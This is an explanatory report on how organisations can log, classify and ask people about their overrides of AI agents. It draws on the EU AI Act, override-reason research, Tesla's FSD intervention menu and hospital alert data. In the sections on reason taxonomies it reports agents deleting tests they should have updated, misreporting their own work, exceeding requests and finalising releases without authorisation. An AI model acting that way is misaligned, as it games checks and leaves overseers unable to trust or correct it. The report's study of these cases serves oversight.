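Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and halt it safely. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. It has no general requirement to record the reason for an override.

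The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so an organisation should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system. The hypothetical database agent would probably not count as high-risk unless the database were part of critical infrastructure.

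Huang criticises Article 14 for not specifying whether people must oversee single operations or whole outcomes. Huang says Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI goes further by calling for limits on what agents may do, human accountability and continuous monitoring, but argues that it still relies on spotting risky actions one at a time and so could miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps. Organisations can partly address this by grouping log entries by task, but only if someone reviews the sequence.

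Sato's draft is more specific about what to record and defines six human decisions: approve, approve with constraints, redirect, terminate, defer and approve with payment. A "Decision Rationale Record" would capture the person's reasoning, and a separate declaration would give the reason for the rule that sent them the case. With both, a reviewer could tell a bad rule from a bad decision made under a good rule. In one of Sato's examples, an oncologist approves the next cycle of chemotherapy within a certain time window, and the record includes the clinical reasoning.

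The draft is not binding. Sato published version 07 on 5 September 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The front page describes such drafts as work in progress, and this one expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Under the draft, a component outside the agent pauses the session and asks a person to decide, and only that component can start the process. This suits a refusal at a permission prompt, but an engineer who interrupts a restart without being asked would be acting outside the process, so the organisation would need another way to collect the reason.

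### Privacy, retention and protection against alteration

Useful detail is often sensitive. A full command can contain a password or a customer's name, and response times can be used to monitor staff. Claude Code leaves out prompts and command details unless an administrator asks for them. Cowork always exports both, together with the user's email address, so the organisation has to filter the data after receiving it. OpenAI advises leaving out prompt text unless company policy explicitly permits storing it. But OpenAI records its own staff's prompts, because its security team uses them with the approval decisions to work out whether an alert reflects an honest mistake or an attack.

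A workable compromise is to keep the decision, times and outcome widely readable and restrict access to the commands and the reason. In the invented example, the reason field could contain the customer's reference number instead of their name.

A log entry can outlast the transcript it refers to. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, while exported events last as long as the organisation stores them. If an entry only points to the transcript, a reviewer two months later may find the decision but not the conversation around it. The organisation can keep transcripts for longer, or copy the relevant part into the restricted record when the override happens.

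An agent that can edit files on a machine may be able to edit the transcript stored there, so the main copy should be somewhere the agent can't write to. The Codex guide recommends write-once storage, which it calls tamper-proof. Such storage prevents later changes but can't reveal events that never reached it. Numbering entries consecutively helps with that, as does including in each entry a digest (a short code calculated from the content) of the previous one. If someone removes or changes an entry, the digest in the next entry no longer matches. An engineer who needs to correct a reason should add a new entry that refers to the old one.

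### A complete entry for the database restart

All the values below are invented. In this version, a preset rule allows restarts without a prompt, and the restart has several steps, so the engineer can halt it before the database shuts down.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | 412, part of disagreement 187 |
| Task | Investigate slow responses from the orders database |
| Proposed action | Restart the database: block new connections, wait up to 60 seconds for running queries, shut down, start again |
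| Agent and model | Infrastructure agent 3.2, with the exact model version |
| Rule in force | Rule 17: restarts need no prompt. Approvals required: none |
| Permission decision | Accepted by rule 17 at 14:05:00. No person asked |
| Shown to the operator | At 14:05:02, "Restarting orders database: slow responses". Running queries not shown |
| Operator and authority | Employee 2291, confirmed by company sign-in. On call for databases according to the rota |
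| Override attempted | Interruption, stop command sent at 14:05:09 |
| Effect | Halted partway at 14:05:11, according to the database server's log. New connections blocked, shutdown not begun |
| Instruction to the agent | "Do not restart this database or end its queries before 17:00" |
| Reason | "Customer 88 is migrating data into it. We agreed the time by phone this morning." Written at 14:12 |
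| Evidence for the reason | Migration visible among the running queries. No written record of the call |
| What happened next | Engineer allowed new connections at 14:06. Agent made no further attempt. Migration finished at 16:20 |
| Digest of entry 411 | Calculated by the log server |

Claude Code's decision event would fill only a few of these fields. The organisation would have to assemble most of the others from the transcript, the server's log and the rota, and only the engineer could supply the phone agreement.

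## Choosing the list of reasons

The entry for the invented database restart gives the reason in the engineer's own words. A reviewer can learn a lot from one such explanation, but must sort hundreds of them before counting them. Sorting them requires reason codes, which are fixed categories for why someone overrode the agent. A taxonomy is the full set of codes, with their definitions and the rules for choosing among them.

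Researchers published several such lists for AI agents in 2026, and the lists use different categories. The same stopped restart can count as an agent error in one list and as missing information in another.

### Lists from research on agents

Anthropic used a Claude model to group 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason, and staff then merged and renamed some of the groups. The five most common reasons were:

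- to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%);
- Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%);
- the user had received enough help to continue alone (7%);
- the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or committing the code (7%);
- to change the requirements during the task (5%).

The five reasons account for 68% of interruptions, so about a third had other reasons. The largest group also combines cases where the agent lacked information, such as an agreement the user made by phone, with cases where it made a mistake, such as editing the wrong file. These two kinds of cases need different fixes.

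*SWE-chat* divides pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In a correction, the user points out an error, adds context or changes a requirement. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead. A typical failure report is "I get a 404 now". Everything else is non-pushback, including small follow-up requests such as a new colour for a button. These categories depend heavily on how the user phrases the message. For example, "undo that" is a rejection, but "undo that and use the other file" is a correction, even if the objection is the same.

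Guo and colleagues' three reasons for web tasks are error correction, preference misalignment and assistive intervention. Error correction includes premature actions and agents stuck in a loop. Assistive intervention covers awkward page elements, resources that fail to load and users who take control early to prevent a mistake. If a user asks for shoes under $100 and the agent ignores the limit, the case counts as preference misalignment, although many people would call it an error.

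Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, classified 29 interventions in a system whose agents translate programs from one programming language to another. The agents worked for 28 to 90 hours per program and asked for help when they got stuck, and one of the researchers answered. There were four categories:

- task clarification (10 cases), such as explaining that success meant passing every test;
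- workflow clarification (7), such as telling the agents to continue for as long as they made progress;
- correction of misbehaviour (6), for example after a checking agent removed 21 tests that it should have updated;
- design decisions (3), such as which unsafe functions to drop.

The other three interventions dealt with technical faults such as timeouts, and the researchers left them outside the four categories. Many of the 29 interventions answered an agent's question and were not overrides. The list is still a useful model because its categories help identify remedies. The researchers think better instructions and procedures could in principle remove the need for every kind of intervention except design decisions.

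Surveys produce another kind of list. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working and let them choose several reasons. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than the developer had asked (51%). Fewer developers chose an agent being about to modify off-limits files (35%) or run a risky command (34%). These are percentages of developers, not of overrides, so someone who stopped a risky command once counts as much as someone who does so every day. After the researchers reassigned "Other" answers that matched an existing option, "Other" made up at most 3% of responses to any question. This may be because the options were nearly complete, but people also tend to choose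 a listed answer that is close enough.

### Overrides without an agent error

The way researchers select cases can exclude some reasons. *Wink* (2026) drew on coding sessions in which users had clicked "Dislike". Its categories are all faults of the agent: departures from the user's specification, reasoning problems such as endless loops, and failed tool calls. An engineer using this list who stopped a sensible restart because of a phone call would have to choose a fault that did not occur.

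Such cases are probably common. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes earlier work by Watanabe and colleagues on 92 pull requests (proposed code changes) that Claude Code wrote and developers rejected. Most were rejected because of the project's circumstances, for example because the team preferred another solution or the change was too large, and fewer because of flaws in the code.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how developers responded when agents commented on their code. The most common reason for not adopting a comment was coded as "Intentional Design Decision", meaning that the code was written that way on purpose. Core developers accounted for 81 of these 112 cases (72%), but for only 48% of the cases in which the agent's suggestion was incorrect. This difference suggests that the two codes capture different things, because recognising a deliberate design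 choice takes more knowledge of the project than spotting a false statement. The agents in this study were giving advice, though, and developers may have other reasons for stopping an action.

### Separate fields for symptom, cause and outcome

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) described each case in several fields instead of assigning it to one category. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 coding sessions, 5,785 of them from *SWE-chat*. The model then assigned the codes.

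| Field | Codes and shares |
|---|---|
| Symptom, one or more | Violated an explicit constraint 38%; misread the developer's intent 27%; misreported its own work 23%; faulty implementation 18%; wrong diagnosis of the project 12%; went beyond the request 10%; malformed command or tool call 3%; other 0.3% |
| Cause, at most two | Failed to follow a clear instruction 36%; cannot determine 27%; underspecified instruction 15%; acted before gathering enough information 11%; expanded the scope 9%; lost earlier context 4%; default behaviour overrode a constraint 2% |
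| Severity of damage | Effort or trust only 90.5%; system damage, easily reversed 8.4%; system damage, hard to reverse 0.07%; no damage 0.08%; unobservable 0.9% |
| Location of system damage | Code or task 76%; project 19%; external systems 4%; environment or configuration 2% |
| Resolution | Unknown 91%; resolved 9% |
| Who resolved it, if resolved | Agent after pushback 91%; developer took over 6%; agent without help 3% |

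With separate fields, a reviewer can distinguish an agent that broke a rule because it lost track of an earlier message from one that broke it because its default behaviour interfered. The two agents need different fixes, but a single code for "broke a rule" would hide the difference.

However, the symptom and cause fields overlap too much. For 67% of the episodes in which the agent went beyond the request, the cause was recorded as expanding the scope, which is nearly the same thing. The most common cause, failure to follow a clear instruction, is used when there is no more specific explanation. "Acted before gathering enough information" is more useful. It accounted for 41% of the wrong diagnoses, and a developer could respond by making the agent run more checks first.

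The list also lacks a symptom for an agent that is slow or hanging, the second most common reason in Anthropic's data, and a code for an operator who knew something the agent could not have known. Tang and colleagues studied breakdowns between developers and agents, so their codes describe what went wrong rather than why a reasonable action was unsuitable at the time.

### The AHRQ list for clinical recommendations

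The most developed list from outside agent research concerns clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians or patients alerts and recommendations. An override here usually means declining advice or going ahead despite a warning. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published the list in July 2024. In the accompanying report, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, found no standard or widely adopted taxonomy. Each system seemed to use its own terms, which made it hard for one hospital to learn from another's overrides. ("PC CDS" stands for patient-centered clinical decision support.)

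The team found override reasons in 30 articles and collected 150 more from six organisations: three health systems, two developers of decision-support tools and a vendor of electronic health records. It grouped the reasons under headings based on an existing framework and changed the headings when the reasons did not fit. Eight team members then sorted the reasons under the draft headings (card sorting), while four experts gave feedback in interviews. After revising the list, the team interviewed six people, including clinicians and patient representatives. Finally, it tested the categories on free-text reasons from another study and reworded some categories where team members had chosen different codes.

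The result has six domains and 27 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Does not apply to the patient | Not eligible; contraindication (a condition that makes the treatment unsuitable); existing reason or order for the planned action; recommendation already carried out; recommendation tried before without success; planned action done before without harm; not relevant or a priority in the patient's current health |
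| Unsuitable context | Too little time; wrong point in the workflow; wrong recipient; more information or advice needed |
| Issues with the evidence | Conflicts with newer evidence; conflicts with expert advice; conflicts with the institution's policy; recipient disagrees or lacks trust |
| Concerns about health outcomes | Benefits outweigh risks; someone has acted to reduce the risk; recommendation likely to cause harm |
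| Patient's preferences or values | Fear of discomfort; unwilling to change behaviour or sees no need; cultural or religious reason |
| Not convenient or feasible | Too little support from carers or others; treatment unavailable; technical problem; cost or insurance; recipient does not understand what to do; physical, emotional or psychological barrier |

The category "Patient refuses/declines (no context given)" covers refusals without an explanation. Boxwala and colleagues included it because such entries are common, but set it apart to discourage its use.

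Each hospital can keep its own wording on the screen, and an analyst then maps the local reasons to these shared headings, which clinicians are not supposed to choose from directly. For example, "Contraindication: Hyperkalemia" and "Contraindication: Brain injury/edema" both become contraindications. The list also separates the reason someone gives from the technical fault behind it. If a doctor declines a drug because of an allergy, the code is contraindication, and finding out why the software missed the allergy is a separate investigation. The same separation would suit agent logs, because an operator can often explain an objection without knowing what went wrong inside the agent.

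The evidence behind the list is uneven. All the articles about decision-support tools covered tools for clinicians, so the team took many of the patients' reasons from interviews and from research on why people don't follow medical advice. Two of the 27 subdomains, technical problems and physical or psychological barriers, had no example from a real system. The team collected reasons mostly from fixed menus, which can contain only the reasons their designers thought of. The team did not formally validate the list and called it an initial version that would need updating.

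### Four questions in one list

Most of these lists mix as many as four questions: what the agent did wrong, what the operator knew, what the operator wanted, and what the operator did next. In the clinical list, the software that made the recommendation takes the agent's place.

| List | What the agent did wrong | What the operator knew | What the operator wanted | What the operator did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
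| Anthropic | Slow, hanging or excessive; corrections | Missing technical context | Changed requirements | Continued alone; took the next step |
| *SWE-chat* | Failure report; correction of an error | Correction that adds context | Correction that changes direction | Rejection, such as reverting the work |
| Guo and colleagues | Error correction; trouble with web pages | No code | Preference misalignment | Took control early |
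| Wang, Paulsen and colleagues | Misbehaviour | No code | Task or workflow clarification; design decision | No code |
| Wu and colleagues | All five reasons listed above | No code | No code | No code |
| Tang and colleagues | All symptoms; most causes | No code | Underspecified instruction | Developer took over |
| Boxwala and colleagues | Outdated evidence; wrong time or recipient | Contraindication; already carried out | Patient's preferences or values | Acted to reduce the risk |

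Anthropic's list and the one in *SWE-chat* are the only agent lists in the table that cover the operator's knowledge, and both combine it with corrections of mistakes. The shares in different lists are therefore hard to compare. Anthropic's 32% includes cases where users supplied missing facts, while Tang and colleagues' 38% for violated constraints covers only cases where the agent broke an explicit rule.

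The invented restart gets a different code almost every time.

| List | Code for the stopped restart |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Missing technical context or corrections |
| *SWE-chat* | No pushback code for the stop itself; correction for the engineer's message afterwards |
| Guo and colleagues | Error correction (premature action) or assistive intervention (taking control to prevent a mistake) |
| Wang, Paulsen and colleagues | Task clarification, as the nearest fit |
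| Wu and colleagues | Risky or destructive command |
| Tang and colleagues | Symptom: went beyond the request. Cause: acted before gathering enough information. Severity: easily reversed. Resolved by: developer took over |
| Boxwala and colleagues | Contraindication |

Some of these choices are debatable. The agent's task was to investigate slow responses, so a restart arguably went beyond the request, but another annotator (a person or model that assigns codes to recorded overrides) might say fixing the problem was part of the job. The clinical code fits surprisingly well, because restarting a slow database is a normal treatment and the migration is a condition that makes it unsuitable. None of the codes records that the engineer had made an agreement by phone.

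### Building a list from real cases

An organisation should start by deciding what it will do with the codes. If two codes would always lead to the same response, it probably needs only one of them. For example, a team that can change both the agent's instructions and its access to data needs separate codes for an agent that ignored an instruction and one that lacked a fact.

The next step is to collect real overrides of every form, including edits, takeovers and silent changes. A sample of refusals alone would miss people's reasons for interrupting an action halfway. Tang and colleagues began with 100 random records. Two researchers independently wrote codes for them, then agreed on a first list. An organisation with only 30 overrides could use them all and add invented cases for rare but serious events, marked as invented so that they don't enter the statistics.

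The four questions should then become four fields. A database team might begin with these codes:

| Field | Possible codes | The restart |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the agent's action | No fault; ignored an instruction; went beyond the task; did not check available information; technical mistake; slow or stuck; cannot tell | Did not check available information |
| What the operator knew | Nothing beyond the agent's information; other work in progress; agreement with a customer or colleague; company policy; history of the system; cannot tell | Agreement with a customer |
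| What the operator wanted | Same action later; smaller action; different action; no action; cannot tell | Same action later |
| What the operator did next | Gave an instruction; repaired the effects; finished the work; handed back control; nothing | Repaired the effects; gave an instruction |

The fault code in this example depends on a rule for borderline cases. One workable rule is that the agent is at fault for missing a fact only if it could have found it with its tools. The migration was visible among the database's running queries, so the agent should have checked them before restarting. If the migration had not been due to start until 14:10, the agent would have had nothing to find, and the right code would be "no fault". In both cases the phone agreement belongs in the second field.

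Rules like this work best with examples. In the instructions for *SWE-chat*, "it doesn't work" is a failure report, while "I don't want that" is a rejection even if the code works. Two annotators refined the instructions until they agreed on all the labels for ten cases, then labelled another 90 independently. A separate test is needed to check whether people apply the rules consistently.

Every field also needs a way to record uncertainty. "Cannot tell" means that the record doesn't contain the answer, "other" means that the answer is clear but isn't on the list, and "no reason given" means that the operator left the field empty. A rise in "other" suggests that the list needs a new option, and a rise in "cannot tell" suggests that the log needs more detail. Tang and colleagues chose "cannot determine" for the cause of nearly half of the episodes with faulty code, partly to discourage guessing.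 Without that option, annotators would have had to invent causes, and readers couldn't have distinguished these from the real ones.

Annotators should be able to choose several reasons, because one override can have more than one. About 30% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data had at least two symptoms, for example when an agent broke a rule and then reported that it had followed it. When annotators choose several reasons, the percentages for all reasons add up to more than 100%, which can confuse readers of a chart. If annotators also mark one reason as the main one, a chart of main reasons will add up to 100%, although they will sometimes disagree about which reason is the main one.

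Before using the list, the team should test it on cases that weren't used to build it. Tang and colleagues had a model apply their draft codes to every episode, then examined ten records per category to decide which codes to split, merge or redefine. The list stopped changing after three rounds.

The list needs a version number, and each coded entry should include it. Suppose version 1 has a code for "missing information", and version 2 splits it into "did not check" and "could not have known". If the team used the old code 30 times in June and the two new codes 12 and 15 times in July, the comparable totals are 30 and 27. An analyst who overlooked the change might compare 30 with 12 and conclude that the problem had more than halved. A retired code should never be reused with a new meaning. Keeping the operator's original words lets the team recode old entries when the list changes.

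### Short lists and long lists

A short list is quicker to use and leaves more cases in each category. If the engineers override the invented agent 40 times in a month, five codes would have eight cases each on average, but 27 codes would have one or two. With so few cases, a rise from one to three could easily be chance. Malformed commands made up 3% of episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, and a code that rare would come up about once a month.

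The codes in a short list, such as "wrong action", may be too vague to act on. Broad codes also make a new problem harder to notice, because the new cases are counted in a category that was already large.

Frequency should not be the only test for keeping a reason's code. Tang and colleagues merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction" because it was rare, at 0.11%, and meant nearly the same thing. They kept a separate code for damage that was hard to reverse, although it applied to only 11 of the 16,118 episodes. In most of those 11, the agent acted without authorisation, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. An organisation would want to investigate every such case.

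A two-level list can combine the advantages of broad and specific reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) sorts 306 rejected fixes into four themes and 14 sub-themes, an average of about 22 fixes per sub-theme. A small team could report the broad themes every month and compare the sub-themes only after collecting a year of data.

Operators and analysts can use different levels of detail. An engineer who has just stopped a restart might choose from four or five reasons in familiar words, such as "other work in progress", and add a sentence of explanation. An analyst with more time could then assign the detailed codes. This follows the AHRQ approach of mapping local wording to shared categories, but it works only if the operator's choice and explanation give the analyst enough information to assign those codes.

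## Asking the operator for a reason

Operators can explain an override only if asked, and how they are asked affects the answer. Claude Code and Codex have no field for a person's reason, so most of the evidence comes from outside agent software. In 2026 Tesla asked drivers why they had taken over from its driving system. Between 2015 and 2017, two Saudi hospitals asked physicians why they had overridden medication warnings. Many of the answers in both cases explained nothing, judging by the drivers' accounts and the hospitals' records.

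### When to ask

A stop must take effect before any question appears. If the engineer in the invented example had needed to give a reason before the agent would halt, the shutdown would have drawn closer while the engineer read the options. Even after the halt, the engineer had to allow new connections again before writing down the reason.

When an operator refuses an action at a permission prompt, there is more time to ask for a reason because the agent is waiting for the answer. The harness can also pass the reason to the agent before it tries another way to get the same result.

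Asking the next day is too late for many details. By then the engineer may have forgotten what was on the screen and will know that the migration succeeded, which could make the decision seem more certain than it was at 14:05. A reasonable time to ask is when the agent is idle and the affected system is healthy again, or at the end of the shift if that comes first. The question should include the tool call and the time of the stop, especially if the operator has overridden the agent several times that day.

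### Tesla's intervention menu

Tesla asked drivers for a reason immediately after a takeover, when they most needed to watch the road. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay attentive and ready to intervene. An earlier version of the question was optional. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11* describes a small card that asked what had happened and invited the driver to record a short voice message. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that the prompt disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

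In April 2026 Tesla added a menu, which it then revised several times.

| Date in 2026 | Options | Change |
|---|---|---|
| About 23 April | Critical, Comfort, Preference, Other | First menu |
| Late April | Critical, Discomfort, Preference, Navigation | "Navigation" replaced "Other"; no way to dismiss the prompt |
| About 1 May | The same | Smaller menu that no longer covered other controls |
| 17 May | Critical, Navigation, Parking, Other | "Parking" added and "Other" restored; "Discomfort" and "Preference" removed |
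| By 20 June | The same | Drivers could no longer clear the prompt at once with an empty voice note |
| 21–22 November | None | Menu absent from the first cars with version 15 |

The prompt stayed on the screen until the driver chose an option or recorded a voice note. Electrek reported that some drivers tapped an option at random because none fitted. Others cleared the prompt without looking at the screen by pressing the microphone button on the steering wheel twice, which sent an empty note.

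Tesla then closed this shortcut by making drivers wait about three seconds before they could stop a voice note, so choosing an option was quicker, according to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026). The change probably made the data worse, because an analyst can discard an empty recording, but a random tap on "Parking" looks like a real answer. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that by November, many owners were so annoyed that they pressed "Critical" every time. These accounts come from car journalists and enthusiasts, and none gives the number of drivers who did this.

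Tesla has said little about the results. LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026) reports that on 17 June chief executive Elon Musk wrote that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason" for interventions and that critical safety interventions were extremely rare. Musk did not say whether he was drawing on the menu answers. If many drivers were already pressing "Critical" out of annoyance, the raw answers would probably not have made critical interventions look rare, so Tesla may have relied on other data.

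Infobae cites Not a Tesla App's view that the answers directly influenced which features Tesla developed first. Version 15 uses a driver's parking history to choose a spot, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). But Tesla could have identified the parking problem by looking at where drivers took over, without asking them why.

It is unclear why Tesla removed the menu. The company may have given in to complaints or decided that it no longer needed the answers. The removal makes one of Tesla's claims harder to interpret. Tesla says version 15 improved the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that Tesla has defined neither a critical intervention nor the baseline. If drivers' menu choices contributed to the earlier rate, removing the menu could lower the rate even if the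 car drove no better.

### Whether to require an answer

The main argument for requiring a reason is that the overrides people choose to explain may not be typical. Suppose engineers make 80 routine overrides and 20 emergency ones. If they explain 80% of the routine overrides but only 30% of the emergency ones, when they are busiest, the organisation receives 64 routine explanations and 6 emergency ones. Emergencies would then make up about 9% of the explained overrides, although they were 20% of the total.

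Accountability is another argument for recording a reason for every override. If the entry for a restart gives no reason, a good response rate on other entries doesn't help someone investigating that restart.

However, requiring a reason does not guarantee that operators will give one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4,446,730 alerts at the two Saudi hospitals. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them, prescribing the drug without changes. The system required them to select a reason, but for 37.7% of the overrides they chose the option "No Overridden Reason Selected". Tesla's menu also had a gap, since Teslarati reports that it did not appear if the driver was on a phone call.

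The number of questions probably contributed to the poor answers. The hospitals recorded about 4,500 overrides a day over the 31 months. If each answer took five seconds, physicians together would have spent more than six hours a day explaining overrides. A single prescription could also produce several alerts. For example, a physician who combined tablets of different strengths to reach a 9 mg dose of the blood thinner warfarin might get several warnings about duplicate drugs.

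One argument against requiring a reason is that the question distracts the operator, which is dangerous in a moving car and can also matter to an engineer repairing a server. Another is that some operators will give false answers, which distort the counts of rare categories most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 takeovers are critical, and annoyed drivers who always press "Critical" account for 100 of the 1,000. If the other 900 include 18 critical ones and are all labeled correctly, the log will show 118 critical takeovers, almost six times the true number. If the annoyed drivers could skip the question and did, 18 of the 900 answers would be "Critical", which matches the true rate of 2%.

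Requiring a reason also makes overriding slightly harder, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the override does. A physician who overrides a medication alert sets aside a safeguard, so some extra effort may be reasonable. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend completely blocking some orders that trigger serious allergy or interaction alerts. But when a person stops an agent or takes the wheel, the override is the safeguard, and extra effort could discourage people from acting when they should. Tesla's May update also began showing drivers their longest distance without an intervention, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026). Some drivers might hesitate to break a long streak, although there is no evidence that anyone delayed a takeover for that reason.

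Neither Tesla nor the hospitals compared compulsory and optional questions among similar people, so the effect of compulsion can't be separated from the effects of poorly chosen options or too many prompts. An organisation with enough engineers could test this by randomly assigning half to a compulsory question and half to an optional one for a month. It could then interview both groups about a random sample of their overrides, including the unexplained ones, and check how often the logged reason matched the fuller account.

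### Menu, free text or voice

Menu choices are quick to enter and easy to count, while free text takes more effort but can record reasons the menu doesn't list. In the Saudi hospitals, a free-text box appeared after the physician chose from the menu. Physicians wrote something in only 13,461 cases, or 0.3% of overrides. Of those entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so only about one override in a thousand came with readable text.

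Some of the readable text added little, such as "Allowed by doctor", which gives no medical reason. But one physician gave an explanation that no menu option could have conveyed. The patient was struggling because the refills were due on different dates, and so had received all the prescriptions that day.

The hospital figures are a poor test of free-text reasons for overriding agents. Physicians faced constant warnings and had already answered one question when the text box appeared. An engineer who stops an agent a few times a week has more time to write a sentence, and may have more reason to if colleagues will read it.

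Spoken reasons suit people whose hands or eyes are busy. Not a Tesla App noted that Tesla's voice notes were hands-free and allowed more detail than the button they were replacing. An on-call engineer who has picked a menu option on a phone might also find it easier to add a sentence by speaking than by typing. The organisation would have to transcribe the recordings and, as with written reasons, restrict access to them. It should also check for silent recordings, which a simple count of responses would include as answers.

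### How to word and order the options

The most common choice in the Saudi hospitals was "Physician Approved Override", which accounted for 43.4% of overrides. This option doesn't explain the override, because it is true whenever a physician prescribes a drug despite a warning. The record would look the same whether the patient no longer had the allergy or the physician clicked carelessly.

Most of the other options had a similar weakness. "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" identifies the subject of the warning but not what the physician concluded. Physicians and pharmacists chose options about who had approved, reviewed, addressed or judged the matter for 61% of overrides. No option on the menu stated a fact about the patient. "Consulted Physician, OK Received" is useful for accountability because it shows that a second person was involved, but physicians' names are normally in the record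 already.

Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, so physicians who gave vague answers often seem to have had a good reason that the menu did not capture.

Other hospitals have used similar options. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found "physician aware" and "provider approved" among the recorded reasons. The most common reasons, "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", were more informative because they gave a plan or a fact about the patient that a reviewer could later check.

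An option is too general if an operator could truthfully choose it for every override. "Operator rejected the action" and "action not appropriate" are both too general. "Other work in progress" is specific enough, because it would be false if the engineer had stopped the restart for some other reason.

The options should also all answer the same question. Tesla's menu mixed how serious a problem was ("Critical") with what kind of problem it was ("Navigation"), and one takeover could be both. In Teslarati's *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2* (2026), the reviewer took over when the car signalled for an illegal left turn that the reviewer considered dangerous. The reviewer chose "Critical", but other people objected to the label, and the reviewer suggested more concrete options, such as "Traveling Too Fast" and "Incorrect Maneuver". For an agent, an analyst could often judge seriousness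 from the logged action and its effects, leaving the operator to give only the reason.

Concrete options work best when they match the action. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend a different list for each type of alert and cite work by Dekarske and colleagues (2015), who reported more appropriate reasons with customised lists. An engineer who stops a restart might see "other work in progress", "wrong server" and "better done at night". Someone who rejects an email draft could choose from "wrong recipient", "wrong content" and "already dealt with". Analysts can map both lists to shared reason codes afterwards.

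The order of the options matters most when people answer carelessly. Teslarati describes annoyed owners pressing whichever option their finger lands on first, and such people will favour the option that is easiest to reach. An organisation can measure this effect by showing half its operators the list in reverse order. If operators choose "agent misread the problem" in 40% of cases when it comes first but 28% when it comes last, position probably accounts for much of the difference. Each operator should keep the same order, because frequent users learn where the options are and may tap the wrong one if the order changes.

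### "Other", "skip" and "nothing was wrong"

An operator who has no complaint about the agent needs a way to say so. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes taking over from FSD to reverse into a parking spot near a charger, which the system did not yet offer. The writer usually chose "Preference", although this falsely suggested to Tesla that something had been unsatisfactory. Wheelfront criticised the lack of a "nothing was wrong" option for the same reason.

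People who use agents also need an option that isn't a complaint. In roughly one in seven of the Claude Code interruptions that Anthropic studied, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If every option were a complaint, the log would record each of these interruptions as a fault that the user had not noticed or meant to report.

When Tesla replaced "Other" with "Navigation" in April, drivers gained a way to report a bad route but lost the option for any other reason missing from the list. Parking problems had no category of their own until May, so a sudden increase in "Parking" answers that month would not have shown that the car had become worse at parking. In the Saudi hospitals, physicians could avoid giving a reason as easily with "Physician Approved Override" as with "Other", so the fact that they chose "Other" for only 0.8% of overrides does not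 mean that the list was nearly complete.

A "Skip" option makes missing answers visible. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing "No Overridden Reason Selected" from the hospitals' menu. If the hospitals removed it without adding better options, many physicians would probably choose "Physician Approved Override" instead. The share of unexplained overrides would then appear to fall from 37.7% to zero, but the hospitals would know no more about the reasons for overrides.

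Operators who are too busy to answer may be willing to answer later, so a "not now" button should bring the question back after about an hour. The log should record "skipped", "postponed" and "no response" separately. Many "skipped" entries may mean that the options are poor or that operators see no point in answering, while many "no response" entries may mean that the prompt appears when nobody is looking at the screen.

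### Asking about a random sample

An organisation can ask about a random sample of overrides soon after they happen, instead of asking about every one. Each operator then gets far fewer questions, so the organisation can ask for a fuller explanation and send a reminder if no answer comes. Software should choose the sample, since operators may pick the overrides that are easiest to explain.

Suppose a company has 50 teams like the one in the invented example, each with 40 overrides a month, or 2,000 in total. If each explanation takes one minute, operators would spend 33 hours and 20 minutes a month explaining them all. Explaining a random 10% sample of 200 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, saving 30 hours. If 30% of the sampled overrides were due to other work in progress, the true share among all 2,000 would probably be within about 6 percentage points of that.

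A sample can miss rare events. If 20 of the 2,000 overrides prevented serious damage, the sample would have about a 12% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore ask about every override that involves an irreversible action or a failed stop, and sample only the rest. If there were 100 such serious cases, it would ask about all of them and about 190 of the other 1,900 overrides. That would take 4 hours and 50 minutes and still save more than 28 hours. It would also give investigators a reason for each serious case, if the operators answered.

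The analyst must then allow for the different sampling rates. Suppose operators mention an agreement with a customer in 30 of the 100 serious cases and 19 of the 190 ordinary ones. Each sampled ordinary case represents ten overrides, so the estimate is 30 + (19 × 10) = 220 out of 2,000, or 11%. Dividing the 49 mentions by the 290 sampled cases would give 17%, because the serious cases would count for too much.

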